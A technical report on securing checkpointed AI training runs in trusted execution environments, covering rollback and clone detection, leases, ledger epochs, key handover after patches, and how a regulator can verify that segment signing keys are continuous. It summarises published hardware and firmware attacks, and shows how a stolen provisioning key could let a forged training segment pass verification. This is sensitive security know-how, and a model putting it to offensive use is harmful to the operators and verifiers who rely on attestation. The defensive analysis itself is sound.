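*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a weaker guarantee for cloud services that restart often. Its system can limit a rollback attack to a short, fixed window of recent changes. A training job doesn't need this window because it saves rarely enough to record every checkpoint.

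*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* describes a protocol that needs no counters or separate service. Each client of a program keeps a small, constant amount of data about the operations it has seen and sends it with its next request. If the host splits the clients between two copies of the program, it must keep the two groups apart forever, because a client will detect the attack if the groups' histories are ever joined. The program also tells each client which of that client's operations a majority of the clients have seen. A key-value store with this protection had 72 to 98% of the throughput of one protected only by SGX.

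The protocol assumes that all clients behave correctly and trust one another. This is reasonable for a company whose employees share a database. A training run has few clients, and the assumption fails if they are the developer and a regulator who does not trust the developer.

### Why slow counters are fast enough for training

A payment system may need to update its record at every payment, while a training job does so only at each checkpoint. Suppose a job saves every ten minutes for sixty days, or 8,640 times. The table compares this job with a payment system that makes its updates one after another.

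| Record | Time per update | Payments per second | Total wait in the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX hardware counter, slowest model | 250 ms | 4 | 36 minutes |
| Nimble with Azure's table storage | 30 ms | 33 | 4 minutes |
| Nimble with in-memory storage | 3.2 ms | 312 | 28 seconds |
| ROTE on a local network | 2 ms | 500 | 17 seconds |

Even 36 minutes is only 0.04% of the run, and the GPUs can keep training while the job waits for a receipt. Wear would not matter either, since an SGX counter would last twenty years at this rate.

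The delay is a serious problem for programs that write constantly. Chu and colleagues tested the HDFS file system with Nimble. When every write had its own ledger entry, throughput fell below 100 operations per second, and Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast. A training job doesn't write constantly, so it can ignore this difference and choose a service based on its availability and who operates it.

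### Detecting a clone on the same machine

A job can resume from the latest checkpoint while another copy of it is running. Briongos and colleagues distinguish live cloning, which copies a running program's memory, from starting a second instance with the same code and saved state. SGX prevents live cloning but does not stop a host from starting a second instance. Of the 14 vulnerable applications in their survey, seven save no state at all, so rollback protection is irrelevant to them. Nine of the 14 are databases or similar stores, where the host can send different users to different copies.

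The survey also covers Plinius, which trained small neural networks inside SGX. It lists Plinius as protected against rollback by a monotonic counter and marks cloning as not applicable, because it counts only attacks that exploit the enclave's state in a meaningful way. Cloning matters more for a run whose signatures must convince an outsider, since a clone could sign a second training history.

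One application in the survey, Proof of Luck, prevents clones by claiming every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts. A second copy then cannot start because no counters are left, but other programs on the machine can't use counters either.

*No Forking Way* (2023) presents a subtler method called CloneBuster, which needs no trusted third party. It uses the processor's cache, the small fast memory that programs on one machine share:

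1. The enclave selects a group of cache locations that depends on its own code, so identical enclaves select the same group.
2. It fills these locations with its own data.
3. It repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read. A slow read means that another program has pushed the data out of the cache.
4. A classifier decides whether the pattern of slow reads comes from a clone or from unrelated programs.

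CloneBuster adds about 800 lines of code to the TCB. It achieved an F1 score, which accounts for both missed clones and false alarms, of up to 0.99 out of 1, even while another program used the cache heavily in the background.

This would not help server 3, because a copy on server 2 uses a different cache.

### Leases make the old machine stop

In *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) explain that a service needs more than a list of running jobs to keep out a second copy, because the service faces the same dilemma as the migration protocols when server 2 stops answering. They solve this with a lease, which lets one instance run until a stated time. The instance must renew the lease or terminate itself.

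In LLD, a small runtime inside the enclave interrupts the application to check the lease at least once a second and before any system call that could reveal the enclave's state. If another instance has taken the lease, the runtime terminates the enclave. An old copy that the host paused for an hour therefore cannot send out a result when it resumes.

Clocks are never perfectly synchronised, so the lease service adds a margin before it admits a new instance:

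earliest new start = end of old lease + 2ε + P

Here ε is the largest possible error of each clock, and P is the time between checks. The error term is 2ε because the two clocks may be wrong in opposite directions. If server 2's lease ends at 12:00:00, each clock may be off by half a second, and the runtime checks every second, server 3 can start at 12:00:02.

LLD's leases last seconds, but a training job could use longer ones and renew them less often. Server 3 can download the encrypted checkpoint while it waits for the old lease to expire. At 3 GB per second, downloading 980 GB takes about five and a half minutes, so even a five-minute lease would cause no delay.

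Leases require a clock that the host can't slow down, because otherwise the host could make a server continue after its lease had expired. According to Intel, an SGX enclave on a Linux server cannot get trusted time through the SGX programming interface, and some cloud providers use a remote time source instead. Fernandez and colleagues assume a trusted clock with a bounded error and leave its design to future work.

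### Epochs make the old machine's commits invalid

An epoch number can exclude the old machine without relying on a clock. The number rises whenever a new machine takes over the run, and every save must contain the current number. (It is unrelated to training epochs, which are passes through the training data.)

A ledger like Nimble could support epochs without modification if each takeover were an ordinary entry. Suppose that the job saves every 1,000 steps and that server 2 did not lose power at step 52,700 but was cut off from the network. The ledger would develop like this:

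| Event | Entry | Epoch, step and checkpoint hash |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 saves its last checkpoint | 41 | 1, 40,000, h40 |
| Server 2 takes over | 42 | 2, 40,000, h40 |
| Server 2 saves its first checkpoint | 43 | 2, 41,000, h41 |
| Server 2 saves its last checkpoint before the network fails | 54 | 2, 52,000, h52 |
| Server 3 takes over | 55 | 3, 52,000, h52 |
| Server 2 reconnects and tries to commit step 53,000 as entry 55 | Rejected | No change |
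| Server 3 saves its first checkpoint | 56 | 3, 53,000, h53 |

Server 2 tries to append entry 55 because its last recorded entry is 54. The endorsers reject the request because entry 55 already exists. In Nimble's usual procedure, a program whose update fails reads the newest entry and continues from there. A training job must not do this, or servers 2 and 3 could take turns extending the same run. Server 2 should instead read the newest entry, find epoch 3, erase its keys and stop.

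Under the same rule, if two replacement servers, 3 and 4, both try to take over with entry 55, only one can succeed.

Server 3 can take over without anyone establishing whether server 2 is dead, which migration protocols and key-release policies could not safely do. If server 3 takes over too early, the run loses the work server 2 has done since its last save, but the ledger still contains only one history. A hostile host could force needless takeovers, but it could disrupt the run just as easily by switching off the machines.

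Rollbaccine similarly gives each restarted machine a new identity, even on the same hardware, and the machine joins a new configuration that excludes its old identity. A separate service running in TEEs tracks the current configuration, and the recovering machine invalidates all earlier ones.

Epochs stop server 2 from committing, but not from computing or signing. Until it contacts the ledger, it still has the run signing key in memory and can sign a manifest for step 53,000. Each manifest should contain its epoch and entry number, so anyone with access to the ledger, including an outside verifier, can check whether it was committed. For stronger protection, the signing key can stay in the key service, which would check the epoch before each signature.

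### A crash between writing and recording

Each save changes both the storage and the ledger, and a crash can happen between the two changes. Their order determines what server 3 finds. The table assumes that server 2 crashes while saving step 53,000.

| | Write the checkpoint first | Record the hash first |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Complete checkpoints for 52,000 and 53,000 | A complete checkpoint for 52,000 only |
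| Newest entry in the ledger | 52,000 | 53,000 |
| What server 3 can do | Resume from 52,000, or finish the interrupted save | Nothing, because the recorded checkpoint does not exist |
| Cost | At most 1,000 steps | The run stops until someone authorises a return to 52,000 |

If the job records the hash first, server 3 has to reject the checkpoint from step 52,000 as a rollback, even though the operator did nothing wrong. The Lightweight Collective Memory paper describes the same problem with hardware counters. A program that crashes after raising its counter but before saving its state may later wrongly report an attack by an honest server.

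The job should therefore write the checkpoint, wait for the storage to confirm it, and only then record the hash. It should also keep the previous checkpoint until the new entry is in the ledger.

Angel and colleagues also avoid losing the last 1,000 steps. The saved state includes its intended ledger entry number, signed by the program. If a restarted program finds a state exactly one entry ahead of the ledger, it completes the interrupted save. If the original request is still queued, the ledger will accept either that request or the restarted program's, but not both, because they are for the same entry number.

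However, completing interrupted saves gives a hostile host some choice over the result. Suppose the host crashes the job each time the job has written the checkpoint for step 53,000 but not yet recorded it in the ledger. If the job restarts from step 52,000 without a takeover entry, each attempt can produce another valid candidate for the same ledger entry. The host can then present whichever candidate it prefers.

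Burke and colleagues use a countermeasure from Ariadne, an earlier system. After every crash, the recovering program raises its counter from c to c + 2, which invalidates anything an earlier attempt prepared for c + 1. A takeover entry has the same effect in the training example. Once server 3 fills entry 55, nobody can commit a checkpoint that server 2 signed for that entry.

A job that has to convince a suspicious outsider should discard checkpoints that aren't recorded in the ledger and accept the lost steps. The host can still crash the job before it saves and force it to repeat some training. But each restart adds a takeover entry to the ledger, so forty attempts from step 52,000 would leave forty entries.

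### Going back on purpose

Developers sometimes have good reason to resume from an older checkpoint, for example if the model's error has risen sharply or they have found corrupted training data. A strict ban on older checkpoints would prevent these legitimate rollbacks, and a secret override would let an attacker roll back too.

REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, allows authorised rollbacks by saving the old content as a new version with a pointer to its origin, so the counter still rises. Suppose server 3 reaches step 60,000, which it records as entry 63, and the developers decide to go back to step 52,000. Entry 64 would contain epoch 3, step 52,000, the old hash h52, the reason and the approver's name. A later restart would accept the step 52,000 checkpoint because entry 64 is the newest, even though the storage also holds a checkpoint with a higher step number.

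The developers may also want to rule out a checkpoint permanently, for instance because the model had already trained on data they must remove. In REBOUND, they add a record called a tombstone, which makes that version ineligible for any future rollback. Deleting the version from a list would be unsafe, because an attacker who controls the storage could supply an old copy of the list that still includes it.

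REBOUND therefore authenticates the whole history together:

R = Hash( version list, snapshot list, audit log )

Each input is a hash covering the full list or log. A trusted program called a reference monitor seals R with the current counter value. Before any rollback, the monitor checks the requested version, its tombstones and its place in the history against the latest R. An old list fails this check even if it was valid when the monitor sealed it.

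The researchers tested REBOUND on software releases, not training runs. It added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones, and searching the history took under 13 milliseconds after 100 releases. Either delay would be negligible compared with loading a large checkpoint.

An authorised person can still misuse the system. A developer could return to step 52,000 five times with different data and keep the result that looks best. The log would record all five returns and who approved them, but a reader could not tell from it whether the stated reasons were true. If the developer is the party under suspicion, the policy should require a second approval from someone outside the company.

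## What happens to the keys when software changes or hardware is compromised?

Server 3 can identify the latest checkpoint from the ledger, but segment C runs training software that the customer has patched to close a security hole. Even a new GPU driver or a one-line fix in a container changes the measurement, which makes keys tied to the old measurement inaccessible.

A compromised machine causes the opposite problem. Its measurement still matches and it can still unseal its keys, but an attacker may have copied them, so the customer has to decide which signatures to trust.

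### Who can read the keys after an upgrade

The customer can tie the keys to the developer who signs the software, keep a list of approved measurements in the key service, or let the old version transfer its keys to an approved successor. Each method gives someone the power to read the keys.

On SGX, sealing to the signer's identity (MRSIGNER) lets the patched enclave open the old data without any preparation. Intel makes this the default in the simpler of its two sealing functions, and notes that a firm can use it to share sealed data among different applications. An employee who can get a small unrelated tool signed could therefore make it print the checkpoint key, unless the two programs have different product numbers. The processor derives the key locally, so no log would show that this had happened.

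With an allow-list, the customer adds segment C's measurement to the key service's policy before server 3 starts. As with any release policy, whoever can edit the list can obtain the keys. The customer should also remove the old measurement soon afterwards. Otherwise the host can start the old version, exploit the flaw that the patch fixed, and take the keys from its memory. After the removal, however, the job cannot return to the old version if the patch breaks training.

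In a handover, the old version contains a rule for accepting a successor:

1. An approver signs the measurement of the new version.
2. The old version checks this signature and the new version's attestation.
3. It encrypts the keys to the new version's temporary public key.
4. The new version stores them under its own identity, and the old version erases its copy.

The approver gains the power to read the keys, but the rule can require two approvers, such as the developer and an outside reviewer. The developer cannot loosen the rule later without changing the old version's measurement. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the old version may be able to skip the rule.

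| Method | Who could read the keys | After server 2 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Signer identity, with SGX sealing | Anyone who can sign software as the developer | Works only on server 2 |
| Allow-list in the key service | Anyone who can edit the list | Works on server 3 |
| Handover from the old version | Whoever can approve a successor, or exploit the old version | Works if the old version can restart and recover the keys |

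The allow-list suits segment C best because it doesn't depend on server 2. If a run has to be credible to outsiders, the customer can require a second person to approve each change to the list.

### Newer versions can derive older keys

Security version numbers let patched software derive the sealing keys of older versions, but not the reverse.

A hash chain has the same one-way property:

key(v − 1) = H( key(v) )

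Here H is a hash function. Anyone with key(5) can hash it once to get key(4), but nobody can reverse the hash to get key(5) from key(4).

Suppose segment B sealed a file as version 4 and the patched software is version 5. On a machine that can derive the same keys, the patched software requests the version 4 key, opens the file and reseals the contents under the version 5 key. If the host later restarts version 4, the old software cannot open the new file.

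A sealing key can also depend on the firmware version, which limits the choice of replacement server. If server 2 had sealed a file under the cloud provider's VLEK and server 2's current firmware version, server 3 would need firmware at least as new to open the file.

Version numbers don't protect files that the old version sealed. An attacker who obtained the version 4 key can still open every version 4 file, including surviving copies of files that the job has since deleted, and can forge new ones. The patched software should therefore accept a version 4 file once, record the upgrade in the ledger, and reject all version 4 files from then on.

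### After a fix, some keys need replacing

TCB recovery is the process of restoring trust in a platform after someone finds a flaw in its firmware or microcode. It usually goes like this:

1. The vendor releases a fix with a higher security version number.
2. The operator installs it and restarts the server.
3. The platform gets new attestation credentials. An AMD chip derives a new VCEK from the new version numbers, and Intel issues a new certificate.
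4. Verifiers raise the minimum version that they accept.
5. The job attests again and asks the key service for its keys.

The fourth step matters because a hostile operator can leave the old firmware in place. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* gives an example from February 2025, after Google found a flaw that let someone with root access to a server compromise its SEV-SNP guests. Customers could confirm the fix by checking that their attestation showed at least version 4 of the bootloader, 24 of the SNP firmware and 219 of the microcode. A verifier has to check each number separately, because newer microcode does not make up for old firmware.

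Installing the fix changes the sealing key, but it does not change the keys the job had sealed. Suppose a hostile host could read server 2's memory for ten days before the fix. If the job opens its old file and seals the same checkpoint key again, the attacker still has that key and can read every later checkpoint. Re-encrypting the old checkpoints doesn't help, because the attacker may already have copied them.

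The job needs a new wrapping key and new data keys for its future checkpoints, as well as a new run signing key. It should create them only after the fixed platform has passed attestation, because the attacker could also obtain keys created before then.

Google published seven bulletins on confidential VMs between February 2024 and April 2026, so a new one has a fair chance of appearing during a sixty-day run. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 50 Intel and AMD advisories in November 2026. They covered over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

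### Software attacks of 2026

TCB recovery works against attacks that a hostile host carries out in software. Researchers disclosed at least five such attacks in 2026, two of which let the host forge attestations.

| Attack | Public in 2026 | Target | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | SEV-SNP | Can run its own code inside the guest |
| TDXRay | April | TDX | Can infer data from the guest's memory accesses |
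| Fabricked | April | SEV-SNP | Can read and change memory, and forge attestations |
| Skyfall | November | SEV-SNP | Can read guest data |
| Mior | November | SEV-SNP | Can read and change memory, and forge attestations |

StackWarp, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, shows that a signing key can be at risk even if nobody copies it, because an attacker with code inside the guest can request signatures directly. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the remedy for TDXRay to the guest's developer, who has to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. A training job should therefore use a signing library written this way.

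*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates an attack that causes AMD's security processor to initialise the system incorrectly. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack had a 100% success rate and required no physical access. In the same month, Google said it had protected its SEV-SNP machines against an AMD flaw that matches this description.

*Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that leaves critical memory protections uninitialised. *SKYFALL* recovers data left in the processor's cache. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's fixes, SEV firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, are both dated 12 August 2026. But AMD did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. A customer starting an SEV-SNP run in early December 2026 should therefore ask the provider whether it has installed both fixes,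 and check the version numbers in the attestation.

### Physical attacks took keys from fully updated servers

TCB recovery does not help against an attacker who can open the server and tap its memory. In 2025, researchers used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, to extract attestation keys from fully updated machines.

These attacks exploit a tradeoff in server hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up some protection to extend encrypted memory from 512 MB on client machines to 1 TB on servers. The encryption became deterministic, which means the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Server TEEs also lack a freshness check, so the processor cannot tell whether encrypted memory holds the latest value.

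| Attack | Public | Platforms | Equipment cost | Keys obtained or evidence forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | SGX provisioning key; forged SEV-SNP attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key; forged SGX and TDX attestations; a signing key inside an AMD guest |
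| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 | Forged TDX launch measurement |

All four attacks require physical access to the server and control of its software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives attack times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

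Researchers used the WireTap attack to obtain the key of SGX's Quoting Enclave, the Intel program that signs attestations. Anyone with this key can sign any SGX report (The Hacker News, 2025). Another attack, Battering RAM, exposed SGX's platform provisioning key and also let researchers forge attestations on up-to-date SEV-SNP systems (De Meulemeester, 2026).

TEE.fail extended the threat to current servers. Chuang and colleagues took the provisioning key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from an Intel system that verifiers rated "UpToDate". They used it to certify their own attestation keys and sign TDX and SGX reports outside any TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential VM, despite the library's defenses against timing leaks. A run signing key in a coordinator's memory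 is in a very similar position.

The first three attacks are hard to use unnoticed in a busy data center, but the equipment is getting smaller. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that drops selected memory writes. Someone can install it in minutes and then operate it entirely through software. On TDX, the researchers put a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original state, so the victim's attestation still looked normal. The attack worked only in TDX's default integrity mode. A customer can block this way of reading keys by requiring the optional cryptographic mode, but an attacker can still give their own VM the launch measurement of a trusted one.

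Neither vendor plans to fix such attacks on existing processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope and lists the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because it also considers the attacks out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. Security version numbers will therefore not distinguish safe servers from unsafe ones.

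### How a false segment could pass

An attacker could fake part of a run without touching servers 1, 2 or 3. They could buy one suitable Intel server, extract its provisioning key, and generate a "run signing key" on a laptop. They would then sign an attestation containing the measurement of the genuine training software and a hash of the matching public key. A verifier that checks only the signature chain and the measurement would accept the result as segment D, even though no TEE ran it.

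GPU evidence might not reveal the fake. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while still passing NVIDIA's check.

An attacker could also use the same forged attestation to get keys from the key service. If the policy accepts any genuine platform with the right measurement, the service will encrypt the checkpoint key to the attacker. If the policy also allows release of the run signing key, the attacker can then sign as the original run without another attestation.

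The other danger comes from a server that did take part in the run. Suppose technicians find an interposer in server 2 on day 40. The job ran there from day 15 to day 25, and all its attestations from that period are valid. Nobody can tell from them whether the run signing key leaked, so the customer has to assume that it did.

### Which signatures survive a leak

The possible defenses differ in whether they protect signatures from before the leak, after it, or both.

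| Defense | Signatures from before the leak | Signatures from after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| New signing key for each segment | Protects earlier segments | Protects later segments only if the attacker cannot approve the next key |
| Forward-secure signatures | Protects earlier periods | No protection |
| Short-lived keys | No protection without timestamps | Limits misuse to the key's lifetime, given trusted timestamps |
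| Revocation with trusted timestamps | Keeps those with an early enough timestamp | Verifiers reject them |
| Platform allow-list | No protection | Keeps keys from unlisted machines |
| Proof of location | No protection | Keeps keys from machines outside known data centers |

If each segment has its own key, server 1 erases segment A's private key when it stops, so an attacker who breaks into server 2 can sign as segment B but not as segment A. Later segments are harder to protect, because the attacker can also approve a false key for segment C if segment B's key is the only thing that approves it. To prevent this, a fresh attestation, a second approver or an entry in an independent ledger must also confirm the new key.

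A segment can last for weeks, and forward-secure signatures divide it further. The job replaces its secret at regular intervals and erases the old one, while verifiers continue to rely on one public value. A simple version for a sixty-day run starts from a random secret s(1) and uses

s(t + 1) = H( "next", s(t) )

key pair for day t = KeyGen( H( "sign", s(t) ) )

Before it starts training, the job computes all sixty public keys and puts a hash of the list in its first attestation. It then keeps only s(1). At the end of each day it computes the next secret and erases the current one. An attacker who steals s(40) can compute the private keys for days 40 to 60, but would have to reverse the hash to get the key for day 39.

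This protection depends on erasing every copy of the old secret. If an encrypted file from day 10 still contains s(10), an attacker with that file's key can recover all the later secrets. A backup of s(10) in the key service has the same effect. A physical attack device like DDRop could in principle drop the write meant to overwrite the old secret, although De Meulemeester and colleagues did not demonstrate this.

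Revocation tells verifiers to stop trusting a key, but a bare revocation would also discard every honest signature made with it. An expiry date has a related weakness, since a thief can backdate a signature to when the key was valid. Trusted timestamps solve both problems. An independent service signs the hash of each signature together with the time, and a verifier applies the rule

accept if the signature is valid and its timestamp is earlier than T

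where T is the earliest time at which the key could have leaked. The time must not come from the job's own host, which could set its clock back.

In the example of server 2, T is day 15, when the job arrived there, not day 40, when the technicians found the device. If the run used one signing key throughout, verifiers would keep segment A's signatures and reject everything after day 15. With separate keys, the customer can revoke segment B's key alone. Segment C's key remains usable if server 3 generated it independently and a party other than segment B confirmed it. But segment C still started from a checkpoint that segment B signed, so a cautious verifier would want other evidence that the checkpoint was genuine, such as the results of recomputing some of segment B's training steps.

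### Keeping false machines out

A platform allow-list names the specific processors that may receive keys. It stops an attacker who steals a provisioning key from a server at home, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server, which is not on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to use such lists or check location. A list is practical for a training run on a few dozen known servers, but the customer has to update it when the operator supplies an unexpected replacement. The customer also cannot use a list on AMD machines whose provider signs with the VLEK, which hides the chip's identity.

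Proof of location replaces the list with a provider's statement about its own machines. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the provider signs a document that links a machine's identifier to a named owner, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) gives a draft format for these documents, and Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking them.

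The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement directly. It recommends short validity periods, with renewal at events such as TCB recovery, but Intel's tool sets five years unless the provider changes it. An operator can also factory-reset the platform, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsements useless. A reset is sensible after a suspected theft, though it does not repair the memory encryption or protect secrets that have already leaked.

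A dishonest operator could move an endorsed server to another building, where it would keep passing until the endorsement expired. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) finds this weakness in both Intel's method and Data Center Execution Assurance, a proposal from Flashbots. The Flashbots method also uses a TPM to check the host's software and measures response times to detect a distant machine, but it takes more work to integrate.

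A key service that uses attested TLS could send the checkpoint key to the wrong machine, even when the server that attests is honest. Attested TLS combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden that tested seven ways of binding the two together. With all seven, an attacker could make a client verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data to a compromised one.

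Cloud providers differ in whether their attestations show that a VM runs in their cloud. According to the Ritual developer's post, Azure's virtual TPM certificates do show this, while in early 2026 an ordinary Google TDX or SEV-SNP attestation included no comparable statement from Google. Google's Confidential Space does provide a Google-signed token. The developer also found no announced SEV-SNP equivalent of Intel's endorsement.

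None of these checks protects against an insider at the approved data center. If the developer under suspicion owns the building, an endorsement that correctly names the developer gives a regulator little reassurance. The regulator would need the run to take place in someone else's data center, or would need to seal and inspect the servers itself.

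## How can an outsider verify that signing keys are continuous across segments?

Suppose that nobody has stolen a key, and the developer wants to convince a regulator that segments A, B and C belong to one training run. The regulator cannot look inside servers 1, 2 and 3, which may be working for other customers by now. All the regulator has is files: public keys, signed checkpoint manifests, attestations and ledger entries. For each segment, the files have to show that:

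- an approved TEE created the segment's signing key, or received it from a service that releases it only to approved TEEs
- the segment follows exactly one earlier segment
- the segment started from the checkpoint that the earlier segment committed

Segment A has no predecessor, so it has to match a starting record that the developer published before training began.

Two segments could meet all these conditions and still contradict each other. If B and a rival segment both follow A and start from step 40,000, each has exactly one predecessor, but the run has forked. The regulator therefore also needs to know that no segment has two accepted successors. A's signature can show that B follows A but can't rule out another successor, so the regulator needs a record of every successor, such as the ledger that tracks the latest checkpoint.

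### Four ways to link the keys

The simplest method is a shared key, which a key service releases to each segment in turn. The regulator checks one public key, and a crash does no harm because the service still has the private key. But a signature doesn't show which segment made it, and a key leak from any server would cast doubt on the whole run.

With chained keys, each segment creates its own key and the previous segment endorses it. Server 2 generates a key pair in its TEE. Server 1 checks server 2's attestation, signs a statement containing the new public key, and erases its own private key. The regulator has to trust only the hardware and the approved software, not an outside service.

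Server 2 crashed at step 52,700 without signing anything about server 3, which breaks this chain. Segment B could have endorsed a standby key in advance, but the standby's TEE would have had to be running already. The standby could also have started signing while B was still training, so an advance endorsement should count only if the ledger also has a takeover entry for the standby.

A key service can also certify new keys instead of releasing old ones. Server 3 generates its own key and sends the service an attestation. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the service signs a certificate that identifies the run, the new segment and its predecessor. The private key never leaves the TEE that created it, and the method works after a crash. However, the certificate is the regulator's only evidence that C follows B, and whoever controls the service can certify a false successor.

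The last option is to derive every segment's key from a persistent root:

private key of segment i = KeyGen( KDF( root, run identifier, i ) )

The root could be a secret in a key service or one of the SEV-SNP root keys that Paradžik and colleagues describe. Server 3 can then compute its key without help from server 2, unless the root belongs to server 2's chip.

An outsider can't tell that two of these derived public keys share a root, so somebody still has to certify them or publish the full list before training starts. Some Bitcoin wallets use a form of derivation that makes the link visible. Let r be the root private key, G a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, and R = r·G the root public key. Then, with private keys computed modulo the order of G,

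private key i = r + H( R, i )

public key i = R + H( R, i )·G

Anyone who knows R can compute public key i and compare it with the one that segment i used. But an attacker who steals private key i can subtract H(R, i) from it to get r, then use r to compute every other segment's private key, so one leak does as much damage as it would if all segments shared a key.

| Method | What the regulator learns | Whom the regulator must trust | After a sudden crash |
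|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | The signer had the run's key | The key service, its administrators and every machine that has held the key | Works |
| Chained keys | The previous segment approved this key | The hardware and approved software of every earlier segment | Fails without a standby |
| Certified keys | The key service accepted this TEE as the next segment | The key service and whoever can change its policy | Works |
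| Derived keys | Nothing about the link, unless someone certifies the keys or the derivation is public | Whoever holds the root | Works if the root survives |

All four methods also depend on genuine attestations, which a stolen hardware attestation key would undermine.

A run can combine chained and certified keys. In the orderly hand-off from A to B, both segment A and the key service endorse B's key, so a forger would need to deceive or compromise both. After the crash, only the service can endorse C's key. The evidence for C is therefore weaker, and the regulator should be able to see this difference.

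### A record for each segment

A short record can hold everything the regulator needs to compare. The table shows the record for segment C.

| Field | Value for segment C | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Same as for A and B | Keeps out records from other runs |
| Segment number | 3 | Gives the order |
| Previous record | Hash of B's record | Identifies one predecessor |
| Measurement | Hash of the patched software | Identifies the program |
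| Public key | C's new key | Verifies C's signatures |
| Starting checkpoint | h52, the hash for step 52,000 | Fixes where C began |
| Epoch | 3 | Rises at each takeover |
| Newest ledger entry | Hash of entry 54 | Limits how old the attestation can be |

The run identifier must stay the same for the whole run. *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026), which proposes a format for recording the recovery of trained models and other stored data, has a similar rule. The identifier must not depend on the time, the machine, the storage location or a hash of the contents, because a change in any of these would split one history into several.

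Three pieces of evidence accompany the record:

record hash = SHA-384( record )

attestation = hardware signature over ( measurement, firmware versions, record hash )

proof of possession = Sign( C's private key, record hash )

endorsement = Sign( B's private key or the key service's key, record hash )

The 48-byte hash fits in the 64-byte user-data field of the attestation. Because the hash covers the whole record and not just the public key, the host cannot reuse a genuine attestation with a different starting checkpoint. The hash of entry 54 works as a nonce, since nobody could have known it before segment B committed step 52,000. Segment A has no earlier entry, so the regulator supplies a random number for its record.

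Server 3 creates its record in this order:

1. It reads the newest ledger entry and generates a key pair.
2. It fills in the record, signs its hash and requests an attestation.
3. The key service checks the attestation and endorses the record.
4. Server 3 asks the ledger to append the record's hash as entry 55, the takeover entry.
5. It starts training once it has the ledger's receipt.

If another server has already taken entry 55, server 3 erases its new key and stops. The key service's endorsement therefore lets a server try to take over, but only the ledger entry makes it the successor. This also avoids a deadlock if server 3 crashes after step 3. The service can safely endorse a different server, because only one of the two can get entry 55.

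### Checking segments A, B and C

Before checking anything, the regulator needs the hash of A's record, the approved measurements, the processor manufacturer's root certificate, the key service's public key and the ledger's identity. None of these should come from the host. For each segment, the regulator then does the following:

1. Follow the attestation's signature to the root certificate, and check the firmware versions, any revocations and that debug mode is off.
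2. Compare the attested measurement with the record and with the approved list.
3. Hash the record and compare the result with the user-data field.
4. Use the new public key to check the proof of possession.
5. Check that the run identifier is unchanged, the segment number is one higher, the epoch is higher, and the previous-record hash matches.
6. Check the endorsement.
7. Find the takeover entry in the ledger. Confirm that it contains this record's hash and that the entry just before it contains the starting checkpoint's hash.
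8. Check that the segment's key signed its checkpoint manifests and that the ledger lists them under the right epoch.

For segment A, the regulator compares the record with the published one instead of a predecessor's. The results for the example run are as follows:

| | Segment A | Segment B | Segment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and epoch | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Previous record | None | A's | B's |
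| Measurement | Original software | Original software | Patched software, on the approved list |
| Endorsement | Key service | A's key and the key service | Key service only |
| Starting checkpoint | Published initial state | h40, as in entry 41 | h52, as in entry 54 |
| Takeover entry | 1 | 42 | 55 |
| Result | Accept | Accept | Accept, with the missing endorsement noted |

The 700 steps that segment B lost in the crash don't affect the result, because no committed checkpoint contains them.

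Suppose server 1 failed to erase A's private key and the operator has obtained it. The operator wants a different history, so it starts the approved software on server 6 from the step 40,000 checkpoint. The new segment, B′, has number 2, epoch 2, the hash of A's record and the starting checkpoint h40. Its attestation is genuine, and the operator signs an endorsement with A's key.

If the regulator accepts an endorsement from either A or the key service, B′ passes the first six checks. It fails the seventh because entry 42 contains the hash of B's record. The operator can't solve this by appending B′ to the ledger. After segment C has saved step 53,000, the next free entry is 57, and the entry before it contains h53 rather than h40.

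A regulator who saw only A and B′ and skipped the ledger check would accept the forged B′. A regulator who also saw B still could not tell from the signatures which successor was genuine, because A's key signed both records. Requiring the key service to endorse every segment would make the attack harder, but the regulator would still rely on the service to keep a record that A already has a successor.

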